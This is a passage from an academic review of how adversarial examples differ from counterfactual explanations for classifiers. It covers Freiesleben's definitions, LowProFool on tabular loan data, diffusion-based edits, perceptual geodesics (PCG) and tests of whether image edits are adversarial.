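A neuron's activation could reliably correlate with hubcaps and still have no influence on the label, so correlation alone does not show that the network uses the neuron. Researchers can test this with a counterfactual by changing the activation, recomputing the later layers and seeing whether the label changes. However, raising one activation while holding the others fixed may create a hidden representation that no picture would produce, which is the problem of unrealistic inputs again, now inside the network.

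In 2020, Browne and Swift worried that few neurons had a clear meaning. Their best example of a clear one was a neuron, found by Chris Olah and colleagues in 2017, that responds to golf balls, tennis balls, footballs and baseballs. But Olah's group also found neurons with no recognisable meaning, and one that responds to cats, foxes and cars. If that neuron had to reach 0.87, nobody could tell whether the picture needed to look more like a cat or more like a car. Directions that combine several neurons might be clearer, but there are infinitely many to search. Browne and Swift concluded that researchers must either find meaning in the hidden layers or "concede defeat". More recent attempts use directions learned by sparse autoencoders instead of single neurons.

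### Attacks on meaningful columns

Freiesleben objects that adversarial examples also exist for tables whose columns everyone understands. He cites Ballet, Renard and colleagues (2019), who studied false loan applications in *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data*. A bank employee is likely to check an applicant's salary, but may not check how many pets the applicant has. If the model gives some weight to pets, an applicant can cross the decision boundary by lying about their pets.

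The method of Ballet and colleagues, LowProFool, looks for the change r that minimises

L(x + r, t) + λ‖v ⊙ r‖,

where L is the loss for the label t that the attacker wants. The vector v contains the importance of each column, and ⊙ multiplies v and r entry by entry, so changing an important column costs more. They tested the method on four credit datasets with 250 test records each. It changed the label for 86% to 97% of the records, compared with nearly 100% for DeepFool. On the German Credit data, LowProFool's changes were longer than DeepFool's in ordinary L2 distance (0.34 against 0.21 on average), but only about half as large after weighting by importance (0.039 against 0.076).

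Ballet and colleagues included no bank employees in their test and assumed that experts care about each column in proportion to its correlation with the outcome. *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (2024), a later paper on attacking tabular models, notes that nobody had checked this or other proposed measures of imperceptibility for tables against human judgement. Ballet and colleagues also counted every change of label as a success, without asking whether the altered applicant would have deserved the loan. Browne and Swift doubt that such questions always have an answer. Whether a picture shows a tennis ball doesn't depend on what the network predicts, but they argue that a lender's decision itself determines the outcome, so there is no independent truth to compare it with.

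Freiesleben adds that if Browne and Swift were right, people who attack tabular models would use counterfactual methods instead of developing new ones. This part of the objection is weak, because LowProFool is very close to a counterfactual method. Its objective has the same two parts as Wachter's, and the main difference is that its distance weights depend on how closely an expert would look at each variable.

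The pets example is a more serious difficulty. Freiesleben imagines an applicant who gets a loan by claiming two more pets than she has. The statement "You would have received the loan if you had owned two more pets" is clear and reveals a foolish rule in the model. By Browne and Swift's standard it explains the decision, just as a counterfactual about race would, yet the applicant has used the same change to deceive the lender. Browne and Swift could reply that such cases are to be expected because the two searches are formally equivalent. But they also write that adversarial examples arise when the search runs on data with little meaning, and this example contradicts that claim.

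### Readable changes to photographs

Freiesleben's other objection is that some counterfactuals for images are readable even though nobody has named the network's hidden features. *Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (Goyal, Wu and colleagues, 2019) explains why a network assigned a bird to one species and not another by swapping regions between two photographs. In one example, the explanation marks the beaks of a crested auklet and a red-faced cormorant. If the auklet's beak had looked like the cormorant's, the network would have been more confident that the bird was a cormorant.

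The program exchanges cells of the network's last convolutional layer rather than pixels. This layer divides each bird photograph into a 7 by 7 grid and represents each cell by 512 activations. The program tries replacing each cell of the first photograph with each cell of the second, keeps the replacement that most raises the score of the second species, and repeats this until the label changes. For similar species this took 5.3 replacements on average. Goyal and colleagues chose this approach because they thought that optimising pixels directly was unlikely to give interpretable results. Their work supports Freiesleben in that the hidden features need no names, because a person can look at the marked region and recognise a beak. It also supports Browne and Swift, because the search had to use a hidden layer instead of pixels.

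Some of the results are not readable. In one, the program replaced a bird's head with another bird's long legs. In *Making Heads or Tails* (2022), Vandenhende, Mahajan and colleagues measured how often such mismatches occur. When they ran Goyal's method on bird photographs until the label changed, only 8.3% of the replacements matched the same body part in both birds. They then used a second network, trained without class labels, to estimate which regions show the same part, and made the search favour those pairs. With this change and several photographs of the second species to choose from, the share rose to 35.3%.

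Both groups also tested whether the explanations help people learn to tell bird species apart. In the study by Goyal and colleagues, 26 graduate students classified 78.8% of new photographs correctly after seeing counterfactual explanations, and 71.1% after being told only whether their answers were right. The difference was significant only at the 87% level, below the usual 95%. Vandenhende and colleagues hired 25 online workers and tested 155 pairs of species. With randomly chosen photographs, accuracy was 80.5% with their explanations and 76.7% with Goyal's. With photographs chosen because the new method matched body parts better on them, the figures were 82.1% and 64.3%. This selection exaggerates the advantage a user would normally see, but it was meant to test whether matching parts matter. The large gap suggests that people learn more when the exchanged regions mean the same thing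 to them, even though both methods change the same network's prediction.

Browne and Swift's view therefore holds up as an account of when a change explains a decision to somebody, but it does not identify which changes are adversarial. The extra pets explain the decision and also deceive the lender, while swapping a head for legs explains nothing, even though nobody designed it as an attack. Freiesleben agrees that the difference is "semantic in nature", but for him it depends on whether the model's new label is correct.

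## The view that the true label makes the difference

Freiesleben wants a definition that covers every case and does not depend on what anyone intends to do with the changed input. In his view, earlier accounts went wrong by treating the shared optimisation problem as the definition of both adversarial perturbations and counterfactual explanations. Two different kinds of object can meet the same condition, just as the slope of a smooth curve is zero at both its peaks and its troughs. He therefore distinguishes the two by the inputs that the search returns, mainly by whether the model labels those inputs correctly.

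### The definitions

Freiesleben starts from a model f, an input x and a measure of distance d, and defines five terms:

- An **alternative** to x is any input x′ that the model labels differently, so that f(x′) ≠ f(x).
- An **ε-alternative** is an alternative within a chosen distance of x, so that d(x, x′) < ε.
- A **counterfactual** is an alternative at the smallest possible distance from x. Several inputs can tie for this.
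- An input is **misclassified** if the model's label differs from its true label, which usually comes from expert human judgment.
- An **adversarial** is an ε-alternative that is misclassified.

These terms describe lists of numbers. A counterfactual becomes a counterfactual explanation when someone presents it in a form a person can understand, such as a sentence about income.

Suppose a network correctly labels a handwritten 5, and an attacker sets ε at 2. Adding faint speckle produces an image at a distance of 1 from the original. People still see a 5, but the network labels it "6", and no closer image gets a label other than "5". This image is both a counterfactual and an adversarial. A second speckled 5, at a distance of 1.5, also gets the label "6". It is an adversarial too, but it is not a counterfactual because the first image is closer. Closing the lower loop of the 5 produces a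 real 6 at a distance of 6, which the network labels correctly. That image is an alternative, but neither a counterfactual nor an adversarial.

An example of an image that is a counterfactual but not an adversarial example has to come from a different network. If a more robust network labels both speckled images "5", and closing the loop is the smallest change that changes its label, then the real 6 is a counterfactual for that network. Whether an image is a counterfactual therefore depends on how the network labels every image closer to the original.

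Freiesleben's own examples of counterfactual digits are readable, and they come from a search method that also favours realistic images. For an ordinary network, some speckled image would probably be closer in plain L2 distance, so the readable digits would not count as counterfactuals. They count only if d also penalises unrealistic images, which the definitions allow because they leave the choice of d open.

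### A model that is always right

Freiesleben's main argument against the identity view uses an imagined image classifier that gives the true label to every input that has one. An image of a 3 still has a counterfactual, the closest input with a different label, which might be a 9 that looks much like that 3. But no altered image can fool this classifier, so it has counterfactuals and no adversarial examples. The two classes therefore cannot be identical, even if some inputs belong to both.

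The argument depends on the assumption that an adversarial example must be misclassified. Ignatiev and colleagues require only that the prediction change, so by their definition even a perfect classifier would have adversarial examples, though harmless ones. Freiesleben replies that nobody would call a correctly classified input adversarial, since it offers no way to attack the system. Security researchers usually use the word this way.

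The perfect classifier's counterfactuals may also be ambiguous drawings rather than clear 9s. People disagree about some drawings that fall between a clear 3 and a clear 9, and Freiesleben allows that such inputs have no true label. A search for the smallest change that alters the classification is likely to stop at one of them. His conclusion still holds, because by his definition an input without a true label cannot be an adversarial example.

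### Why a counterfactual has to be the closest

Freiesleben's second, less important criterion is that a counterfactual must be as close as possible to the original input, while an adversarial example only has to be close enough for the attacker's purpose. Attackers sometimes prefer a larger change, because adversarial examples farther from the decision boundary are more likely to fool other models too.

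A counterfactual explanation can mislead if it is further from the original input than it needs to be. Suppose the closest change that would get a woman her loan is a higher salary, but the lender shows her a slightly more distant input in which the applicant is also a man. Her gender then appears to be a reason for the refusal, even though the model would have approved her at the higher salary without that change. The changes shown are sufficient for approval, but not all of them are necessary.

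Freiesleben treats closeness to the original input as less important than misclassification, because an alternative that is not quite the closest may still be a useful explanation, whereas a correctly classified input is not an attack.

### Why searches on images usually end in errors

Anyone who thinks misclassification is what matters has to explain why a search that never checks the true label so often returns misclassified images. Part of the explanation is logical. Suppose the model labels x correctly and every input within distance r of x has the same true label. Then any input within that distance that the model labels differently from x must be misclassified. For photographs, people's judgments usually stay the same well beyond the distance at which an ordinary network's label changes.

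Freiesleben's explanation of why the network's label changes so soon starts from the shortage of training data between the classes. The network must still assign one of a few labels to every input there, and neighbouring inputs need not get the same one. Ordinary distance measures such as L2 add to the problem because they ignore how each pixel's value in a real photograph depends on its neighbours, so a small change can easily break those dependencies. Unlike Wachter and colleagues, who consider the resulting images usually impossible, he thinks many are realistic images of a kind that the network has not seen, and that complete nonsense lies farther away.

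On his account, models of tables with only a few variables often extrapolate better, partly because their designers can build in background knowledge. The variables also depend on one another in simpler ways, and changing one or two of them often preserves those dependencies. Many counterfactual methods also keep the search for counterfactuals near the training data. Misclassification is thus a by-product of the setting in which people usually run attacks, and attack methods generally do not guarantee it.

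### Fooling the model and fooling the lender

Freiesleben also distinguishes between the model level and the real-world level. An explanation or attack is at the model level if it concerns how changes to the input change the model's output, and at the real-world level if it concerns how changes to real things change the real outcome. In his example, an applicant reaches the required salary but is by then too old. The explanation the applicant received was correct about the model but was poor advice on how to change the real outcome.

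Attacks can fail at the same step. He imagines a postal service that reads handwritten digits by machine and pays the sender €5 for each letter that goes to the wrong address. An attacker would have to print the altered digit on an envelope, and the printed digit might no longer fool the model, as can happen with other adversarial images when they are printed.

The two levels can also differ because a model's prediction is always an effect of its inputs, while the true outcome may not be. *Deep Backtracking Counterfactuals for Causally Compliant Explanations* (2023) points out that the true outcome may instead cause the inputs, or share a cause with them. For example, an infection causes a fever, so cooling the patient could change a model's diagnosis without curing the infection.

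This distinction exposes a difficulty in the example of the applicant who claims two more pets than she has. Freiesleben's preprint mentions only that she probably would not have to prove the claim. The published version adds that pets merely correlate with repayment, so the model is wrong to count them. The addition matters because a lie is not enough to make an input misclassified. If she earned £30,000 and claimed £45,000, the model might be right to approve someone with the income on the form. In that case the input would not be an adversarial by Freiesleben's definition, which requires the model to be wrong about the input it receives, yet she would have deceived the lender just as effectively.

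### Loan decisions without a true label

The view also requires a true label, and it is unclear what that would be for a loan. If Browne and Swift are right that the lender's decision determines the true label, and the lender leaves that decision to the model, then the model is always right by definition. It becomes Freiesleben's perfect classifier, and even the extra pets no longer produce an adversarial example. To keep that example, Freiesleben needs a standard of correctness that doesn't depend on the model.

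In lending, the true label could be whether the applicant repays. One dataset of home-equity credit lines, for instance, marks customers as bad risks if they fell at least 90 days behind on payments within two years. But a changed input usually describes an applicant who does not exist, so nobody can observe whether that person repays.

Leemann, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Non-Adversarial Algorithmic Recourse*, use the judgment of human experts instead. European data protection law restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, so they consider a bank where a panel can overrule the model. "Recourse" here means a change that would give the applicant a different decision. They don't require it to be the closest such change, so every adversarial example is a form of recourse. The useful kind, which they call non-adversarial, changes the panel's decision as well as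 the model's.

They had no panel to ask about altered records, so they simulated one. For each dataset, they set some records aside and labelled any new record by a vote among the five of these most similar to it on selected variables. They labelled the training data this way and trained small networks on it. Then they ran three recourse methods and three attacks on data about law students, credit applicants, homeowners and criminal defendants. When a change to a record altered the network's label but not the simulated panel's, they made the change 10% larger and tried again, up to five times.

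The PGD attack and DiCE, a recourse method that returns several different suggestions, were usually best at changing both labels. DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack often did better than Wachter's search. In these tables, a method's intended purpose was therefore a poor guide to whether its results were misclassified. Leemann and colleagues attribute the attacks' success to their larger changes, since a method that looks for the smallest change tends to stop just past the model's boundary, where the panel may still disagree. Freiesleben's two criteria therefore conflict when an applicant wants advice, because the closest alternative explains the model's decision most precisely but is also more likely to be misclassified.

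The researchers also tested lower-quality models by flipping a quarter of the training labels at random before training logistic regressions. Accuracy fell by only 1.5% to 5%, but the changes that the methods found became less likely to convince the simulated panel. This agrees with the perfect-classifier argument, in which adversarial examples disappear as the model approaches the truth. The simulation limits the evidence, because the researchers chose which variables the panel considered, and real loan officers may not vote like the five nearest records.

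### The smile and the watermark

In one experiment on photographs of faces, the true label is clear, but an adversarial example is also a good explanation. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), Delzer and Bender trained a network to tell smiling faces from unsmiling ones. They added a watermark to the corner of every picture. In one version of the data, 98% of the smiling faces had a bold watermark and 98% of the unsmiling faces had a faint one. The watermark's boldness was thus a spurious feature, meaning one that is correlated with a class in the data but doesn't determine membership in it. The network reached 94% accuracy on validation images with the same bias, but only 51.3% on test images in which bold and faint watermarks were equally common in both classes.

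They illustrate two ways of changing an unsmiling face so that a network answers "smiling". One edit, which they call a true counterfactual, reshapes the mouth into a smile. The other, which they call a false counterfactual, makes the watermark bolder and leaves the expression alone. If ε is large enough to include the second picture, it is an adversarial example by Freiesleben's definition, because the person is still not smiling.

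Yet the bolder watermark explains the network's decision very well, because anyone can see what changed and an engineer learns at once that the network relies on something irrelevant. Freiesleben can accept this, since his definitions let an input be both a counterfactual and an adversarial example. But it means that the true label helps the engineer interpret an explanation, rather than determining whether a change explains the decision at all. A readable change suggests that the network uses a relevant feature if the true label also changes, and a shortcut if it does not.

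Delzer and Bender used such pictures to repair the network through counterfactual knowledge distillation. This method alters training pictures, and a teacher then labels the altered versions. The teacher would normally be a human expert, but here it was a second network trained on balanced data. If the teacher's label matches the original, the altered picture joins the training set with that label. Accuracy on the balanced test rose from 51.3% to 79.6%. The procedure closely resembles adversarial training, except that the changes came from an explanation method.

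The same procedure left accuracy unchanged at 75.4% on one set of microscope images of breast-cancer tissue. The researchers could not work out why, partly because they did not know the true class of the generated images. A generated image does not come from a patient, so there is no tissue to check for cancer. Researchers avoid this problem by using synthetic tasks in which a known rule determines the true label of any altered input.

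To avoid needing a label for each altered input, Freiesleben proposes treating adversarials as small changes to causally irrelevant features that unjustly influence the prediction. This works well for the watermark, because a person needs to know only that watermarks do not make people smile. It could also work for the pets, if someone knew that owning more of them does not make people repay. But such causal knowledge is often hard to obtain, and Freiesleben doubts that causal models are suited to describing individual pixels.

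### Other criteria in use

Other researchers use different criteria to distinguish counterfactuals from adversarial examples. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Generative Counterfactuals for Neural Networks via Attribute-Informed Perturbation*, require a counterfactual to be likely under the data distribution and the change to be visible to people, whereas adversarial examples are mostly unrealistic and usually inconspicuous. Altmeyer and colleagues explicitly depart from Freiesleben and use the size of the change. *Generative Example-Based Explanations* (2024) defines the two so that they differ only in fidelity to the data distribution, which is high for counterfactuals and low for adversarial examples.

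Another criterion is intent. *Explaining Predictions from Machine Learning Models* (2022), a thesis, describes adversarial examples as meant to fool a model and counterfactuals as meant to explain it. But it also measures the accuracy of its own method to confirm that the results are "informative and not adversarial", which would be unnecessary if intent alone distinguished the two.

The table applies each criterion to four changes. "Counterfactual" here means only that the criterion does not make the input adversarial.

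| Change | Wrong label | Imperceptible change | Off the data manifold | Intent to deceive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faint pattern over the panda | Adversarial | Adversarial | Adversarial | Adversarial |
| Mouth reshaped into a smile | Counterfactual | Counterfactual | Counterfactual | Counterfactual |
| Bolder watermark, same expression | Adversarial | Counterfactual | Counterfactual | Counterfactual |
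| Two extra pets on a loan form | Adversarial if repayment is the standard and pets do not affect it | Depends on what the lender checks | Counterfactual | Adversarial from the applicant, counterfactual from an engineer |

The criteria classify the panda and the smile the same way, which may be why researchers could use them interchangeably for so long. Their results differ when a realistic, readable change exploits a model's mistake. Under the data-manifold criterion, the bolder watermark is a counterfactual because unsmiling faces with bold watermarks occur in the data, although they make up only 1% of it. Delzer and Bender call a change adversarial if it leaves the manifold, but they also note that adversarial examples can exist on the manifold as local errors of the model, so realism cannot be the whole difference.

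Classifying by intent has the opposite weakness, because the same loan form changes category depending on who fills it in. Freiesleben objects that people's aims overlap. An attacker may want a realistic input because it is harder to detect, and an applicant may ask for a counterfactual to learn how to cheat.

His own criterion gives the same answer whoever made the change, and it identifies the watermark as a mistake. But it depends on the true label, and the network receives only pixels. A network trained on the watermarked faces could process a bolder watermark in much the same way as a sound network processes a smile. The true label would then differ between the two cases without any corresponding difference in how the two networks' hidden layers respond.

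## The view that the right measure of distance makes the difference

A search program usually cannot check the true labels of the images it produces, but it can calculate a distance at every step. If a suitable distance kept the search away from adversarial examples, nobody would have to label the results. Wachter and colleagues had already blamed adversarial examples on unsuitable distance measures. Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) built a method on this idea in *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics*. They argue that the search used in adversarial attacks will return explanations if its distance reflects what people perceive. Earlier methods for images had relied mainly on keeping the results realistic.

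### Searching with an image generator

Several methods for images adjust a short latent code z instead of the input itself, as C-CHVAE does for tables. A generator g, trained on many photographs, turns the code into an image. REVISE, which Joshi and colleagues published in 2019, minimises d(x, g(z)) + λ · L(f(g(z)), y′), where y′ is the desired label. This is Wachter's problem with the generated image g(z) in place of x′, except that λ now weights the loss instead of the distance.

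Goldwasser and Hooker leave out the distance term. Their method, Counterfactual Attacks, finds a code z from which the generator g reproduces the original image. It then repeats the step z ← z + η∇f(g(z)), where f is the score of the desired class and η sets the step size, until the score reaches a chosen value. The result stays near the original only because the search starts there and stops early.

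Goldwasser and Hooker tried the method on MNIST and on CelebA, a collection of more than 200,000 photographs of celebrities. In one MNIST example, a network had misclassified a 6 as a 0. The search lengthened the stroke at the top left, and the probability of "6" rose with each step. For the faces, they used StyleGAN3, a generator of high-resolution images, and explained four classifiers, for smiling, youth, attractiveness and gender. The edits are mostly easy to follow. However, they aimed for a method that is easy to implement and did not compare it with many others. The method also depends heavily on the generator. For some faces, even the best StyleGAN3 code produced an image with different eyes or hair before the search began.

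### Realistic images can still be adversarial

A generator keeps the search near the data manifold, but adversarial examples exist there too. The natural adversarial attack searches for them, and Stutz, Hein and Schiele also generated such examples in 2019. Suppose that one number in a face generator's code controls the lighting, and that making the light slightly warmer changes a classifier's output to "smiling". The resulting image is realistic, but it is still an adversarial example because the person in it is not smiling.

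Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *LeapFactual*, point out that a search normally stops just past the boundary the classifier has learned, so an image that the classifier now labels a 6 may lack the features of a real 6. Leemann and colleagues suspected the same cause in tabular data.

Zaher and colleagues diagnose three causes of failure in searches that use a generator:

- Ordinary gradient steps can leave the manifold. A generator stretches and bends the space of codes, so steps of equal length can change the image by very different amounts, and some lead to distorted pictures.
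- The gradient describes only the immediate surroundings of the current code. The search can settle on a nearby adversarial example, or drift to a convincing picture that has little in common with the original.
- A powerful generator can exploit a poor distance measure. It can render variations that count as small and change the label without changing anything meaningful.

Pegios and colleagues addressed the first cause in 2024. They measured each step in the code by the change it produced in the pixels, or in the last-layer features of the classifier under study. When Zaher and colleagues applied these two versions to photographs, many of the results were still adversarial. They attribute this to the measures, because pixel distance matches human perception poorly and an ordinary classifier's features are vulnerable to adversarial attack.

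### Filtering an attack through a diffusion model

A diffusion model is a network trained to remove noise from images step by step. Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2023), in *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, used one to turn an adversarial attack into a visible edit without modifying the classifier. Their method, ACE, minimises

L(F(x′), y′) + λ · d(x′, x),

where F is a filter that adds a moderate amount of noise to x′ and lets the diffusion model remove it again. The classifier receives only the filtered image. Faint speckle does not survive the filter, so it cannot lower the loss, and PGD has to find changes that do survive, such as a different mouth. For the CelebA faces, the filter used 5 of the diffusion model's 50 noise steps. More noise would have altered the rest of the face as well.

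Even this much filtering can change details such as the hairstyle. ACE therefore marks the areas that changed most, restores the original pixels everywhere else, and has the diffusion model blend the two parts. The edits changed more than 99% of the labels for smiling and age on CelebA. On three pairs of ImageNet classes, the rate ranged from 47% to 97%, depending on the pair and the distance measure.

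ACE still uses a distance, but choosing L1 or L2 mainly affected how the edits looked. L1 gave small local changes and L2 gave broader ones. The filter, rather than the distance, stops PGD from returning noise.

LeapFactual changes how the search moves through the codes. Cao and colleagues train a network to transform random noise into the codes of images that a classifier assigns to a given class. Running it backwards removes what is typical of the current class and keeps the rest, such as a person's handwriting style. Running it forwards with another label adds what is typical of the new class. LeapFactual alternates small steps in both directions until the classifier's label changes. It needs the classifier's labels but not its gradients, so a human annotator could replace the classifier. An optional second stage adds slightly more than it removes, which pushes the image past the learned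 boundary and produces what Cao and colleagues call reliable counterfactuals.

On a version of MNIST with measured stroke properties, 98.7% of LeapFactual's edits received the intended label, compared with 82.8% for a gradient search through the same generator. LeapFactual's edits also changed the digits' area, slant and thickness less. For photographs of faces, Cao and colleagues used CLIP, a model that matches images with text, in place of human judgment. After 20 rounds, 99.3% of 1,024 edits received the intended label.

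The most informative experiment used photographs of ten types of galaxy. A classifier trained on a fifth of the data reached 81.1% accuracy. Cao and colleagues then added edited images to the training set, each labelled with the class it was supposed to show. The ordinary edits lowered accuracy to 79.7%, while the reliable ones raised it to 82.4%. Many of the ordinary edits had probably changed the classifier's prediction without really showing the new type of galaxy, even though a generator produced them all.

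### A distance built from a robust network

Zaher and colleagues call their method Perceptual Counterfactual Geodesics, or PCG. A geodesic is the shortest path between two points on a curved surface. PCG measures the length of a path using the hidden layers of an adversarially trained network, because such networks tend to respond to features that people also notice. This robust network is separate from the classifier that PCG explains. In the main experiments, the robust network is a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet to resist perturbations of up to 3 in L2 distance.

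The Jacobian J of a layer is a table of how fast each activation changes as each pixel changes. Multiplying J by a small change v to the image gives the displacement at that layer, and vᵀJᵀJv is the squared length of this displacement. PCG combines several layers into one measure:

G(x) = Σₖ wₖ Jₖ(x)ᵀJₖ(x)

The weight wₖ is 1 divided by the number of activations in layer k, so large layers do not dominate. To measure a change to the latent code instead of the image, PCG multiplies G by the generator's Jacobian on both sides.

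Suppose that an image has two pixels and the robust network has one activation, which rises by 3 for each unit increase in either pixel. Raising both pixels by 0.1 raises the activation by 0.6, so the squared distance between the activations before and after is 0.36. Raising one pixel by 0.1 and lowering the other by 0.1 is a change of the same L2 length in pixels, but it leaves the activation unchanged, so the squared distance between activations is 0.

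PCG represents a path as a series of codes z₀ to z_T, where z₀ reproduces the original image. The path's energy is

E = ½ Σᵢ Σₖ (wₖ / δt) ‖hₖ(g(zᵢ₊₁)) − hₖ(g(zᵢ))‖²,

where hₖ gives the activations of layer k and δt is 1/T. Each term is the squared displacement between neighbouring images on the path. Squaring makes large jumps expensive. Ten steps of length 1 have squares that add up to 10, but a single jump of length 10 contributes 100. A path with low energy therefore changes the robust network's activations gradually and without detours.

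In the first of the search's two phases, PCG picks any real image of the target class, finds its code, and places a series of codes along a straight line from the original's code to this one. It then adjusts the intermediate codes for 200 steps to lower the energy, keeping both ends fixed. If the original is a cat and the target class is dog, the result is a smooth sequence from that cat to the particular dog in the chosen image.

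In the second phase, the far end of the path can move. For 300 steps, PCG minimises E + λ · L(f(g(z_T)), y′), where f is the classifier under study. The weight λ starts at 0.0001 and grows fivefold every 50 steps. At the same intervals, PCG searches the path for images that the classifier already labels "dog" and makes the one closest to the original cat the new end. It then fills in the shortened path with new points.

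The growing weight matters because the energy is lowest when the whole path shrinks to the original image. With λ fixed at 0.0001, only 37% of the final images still had the target label, compared with 95% when λ increased. The choice of the first dog matters less. Zaher and colleagues ran PCG from 15 different dogs for each cat, and the results differed from one another about a fifth as much as two random dogs do.

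### Why an imperceptible change costs so little

Zaher and colleagues write that their measure assigns adversarial perturbations a large distance because robust training suppresses them, but their formula implies the opposite. It measures a change by how far it moves the robust network's activations. If training has made this network insensitive to a perturbation, the distance is close to zero, as with the change in the two-pixel example that left the activation the same. The distance stays small even if the perturbation completely changes the output of the classifier under study.

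This is a problem for the whole view, because any distance that matches human perception has the same property. The two panda pictures look identical, so the perceptual distance between them should be close to zero. A search for the closest image labelled "gibbon" would then rank the image with the faint pattern ahead of any image with a visible change.

Something else in PCG must therefore keep it from producing adversarial examples. The generator probably helps, since its training favours realistic pictures over pixel noise. The starting point probably helps more. A gradient search that starts from the cat can stop at the first adversarial example it meets, while PCG starts from a real dog and moves towards the cat. Zaher and colleagues call this choice of starting point critical. On this reading, the distance makes the path smooth and helps preserve the animal's pose, but an imperceptible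 attack might still be the best solution to the problem as written, and PCG succeeds partly because it does not find that solution.

### Results on animals, faces and leaves

Zaher and colleagues tested PCG on AFHQ (cats, dogs and wild animals), FFHQ (70,000 human faces) and PlantVillage (healthy and diseased leaves). They compared it with REVISE, gradient steps without a distance term, and their own implementation of Pegios's two versions. On the animal images, all five methods changed the label in 92% to 98% of cases, so the comparison mainly concerns the kind of edit they produced.

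The table gives two distances between the original and the edited image. The robust distance and the semantic margin both come from a second robust network that PCG had not used in its search. The margin is the average distance from the edited image to the 16 nearest training images outside the target class, minus the average distance to the 16 nearest inside it. A positive margin means that the edited image is closer to the target class.

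| Method | Pixel L2 distance, animals | Robust distance, animals | Robust distance, faces | Robust distance, leaves | Semantic margin, animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REVISE | 0.73 | 2.70 | 2.78 | 2.87 | −0.48 |
| Gradient steps, no distance term | 1.49 | 2.90 | 2.86 | 3.01 | −0.14 |
| Pegios, pixel measure | 1.32 | 1.85 | 2.41 | 2.28 | 0.03 |
| Pegios, classifier-feature measure | 1.45 | 1.75 | 2.11 | 2.03 | 0.05 |
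| PCG | 1.14 | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.74 |

REVISE has the shortest pixel distance, as expected of a method that minimises it. But pixel distance is a poor guide here, because REVISE's negative margin shows that its edited animals remained closer to other classes than to the target, although the classifier accepted nearly all of them.

PCG's lead in robust distance counts for less, as REVISE's lead in pixel distance does, because PCG minimises a distance of this type and the other methods do not. The semantic margin is better evidence because PCG does not optimise it directly, but it still comes from a robust network rather than from human judgment. The paper reports this margin as 0.74, but as 0.42 in a separate comparison of layers, for what appears to be the same configuration. Both values are far above those of the other methods.

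### The disagreement with Browne and Swift

Browne and Swift held that only the meaning of the altered features separates explanations from attacks. Zaher and colleagues agree that realism is not enough, but they deny that distance must also be inadequate. They argue that a search using a robust distance measure can reach meaningful changes "when guided appropriately".

How far PCG refutes Browne and Swift depends on how much its distance measure contributes to its results. The competing methods differ from PCG in both their distance measure and their starting point, so the comparison cannot separate the two effects. Zaher and colleagues did vary the distance alone when they drew paths between fixed pairs of real images. Pixel distance gave incoherent blends, an ordinary ResNet-50 gave better paths with some fading and sudden jumps, and the robust ResNet-50 gave smooth ones. Because both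 ends of each path were real images, the experiment shows that the robust measure gives better transitions but does not show that it prevents an adversarial result.

Browne and Swift could also cite PCG to support their position. They argued that an explanation of an image classifier must draw on meaning in the hidden layers, and PCG takes its distance from the hidden layers of a network trained on labelled photographs. Zaher and colleagues show that nobody has to name the hidden units first, but they have not shown that a distance can work without meaningful features.

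### Testing whether an edit is adversarial

Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, proposed a test that does not depend on a perceptual distance. They train a second network, starting from different random weights, to imitate the classifier's outputs. They then measure what percentage of the edits that changed the classifier's label also change the second network's label, and call this the non-adversarial rate. An edit that works only because of the classifier's particular weights should not change the second network's label.

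They applied the test to four methods that use diffusion models to keep images realistic: ACE, the related DiME and FastDiME, and their own smooth counterfactual explorer, SCE. In one dataset of faces, a copyright tag was correlated with smiling. Another dataset, Square, shows a plain square on a background whose brightness is correlated with the square's. The table gives the non-adversarial rate for classifiers of one type and, in brackets, the share of attempts that changed the original classifier's label.

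| Data | ACE | DiME | FastDiME | SCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, smiling | 98.0% (99.0%) | 91.0% (100%) | 78.0% (100%) | 92.6% (81.0%) |
| Faces, blond hair | 80.4% (51.0%) | 64.1% (92.0%) | 52.3% (75.0%) | 97.8% (91.0%) |
| Faces with a tag, smiling | 55.9% (34.0%) | 12.4% (88.5%) | 14.8% (57.5%) | 100% (94.0%) |
| Square | 100% (3.4%) | 28.4% (31.9%) | 36.7% (24.0%) | 96.1% (100%) |
| Breast-cancer tissue | 29.2% (56.5%) | 44.6% (93.0%) | 60.0% (77.5%) | 100% (53.0%) |

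The low rates are good evidence that a diffusion model does not by itself prevent adversarial edits. On the tagged faces, DiME changed the classifier's label in 88.5% of attempts, but only about one in eight of those edits also changed the copy's label. The rate should be read with the bracketed figure because a method can score well on very few successes. For example, ACE's 100% on Square is based only on the 3.4% of attempts that succeeded.

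The test also favours SCE. SCE smooths out small irregularities in the classifier by training an imitation of it and searching for edits on that imitation. The test then checks the edits on another imitation of the same classifier, so SCE's edits should be more likely to work there.

*Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, by Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026), points out a more basic gap, which is that the test misses meaningless edits that transfer between networks, as universal adversarial patterns do. On a new run with blond hair, SCE had a non-adversarial rate of 96.5%, but many of its edits had covered faces with masks and odd textures. If the original classifier consistently treats a texture as a sign of blond hair, a good imitation will probably do so too. An edit that passes the test therefore does not depend on one particular set of weights,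 but it may still mean nothing to a person.

For this reason, Bender and colleagues give more weight in the 2026 paper to gain, the share of a classifier's errors on real, balanced test images that disappears after they repair it. A rise in accuracy from 80% to 90% is a gain of 50%. They repair the classifier by counterfactual knowledge distillation, the method that Delzer and Bender used on the watermarked faces. For blond hair, SCE achieved a gain of 23.4% in a single run, while their own method, DiDAE, which edits along learned feature directions, averaged 35.5%. On Square, SCE did better, with 90.6% against 77.0% for DiDAE.

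Bender and colleagues argue that a meaningless edit cannot produce gain because it teaches the classifier nothing. This is slightly overstated, because adversarial training teaches networks to resist meaningless noise, though that resistance need not improve accuracy on ordinary photographs. Gain also depends on the teacher that labels the edits, and it can't be used to judge any single edit. Bender and colleagues themselves call gain a coarse measure, and recommend a study in which people judge unselected edits without knowing which method produced them.

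### Plausible edits and faithful edits

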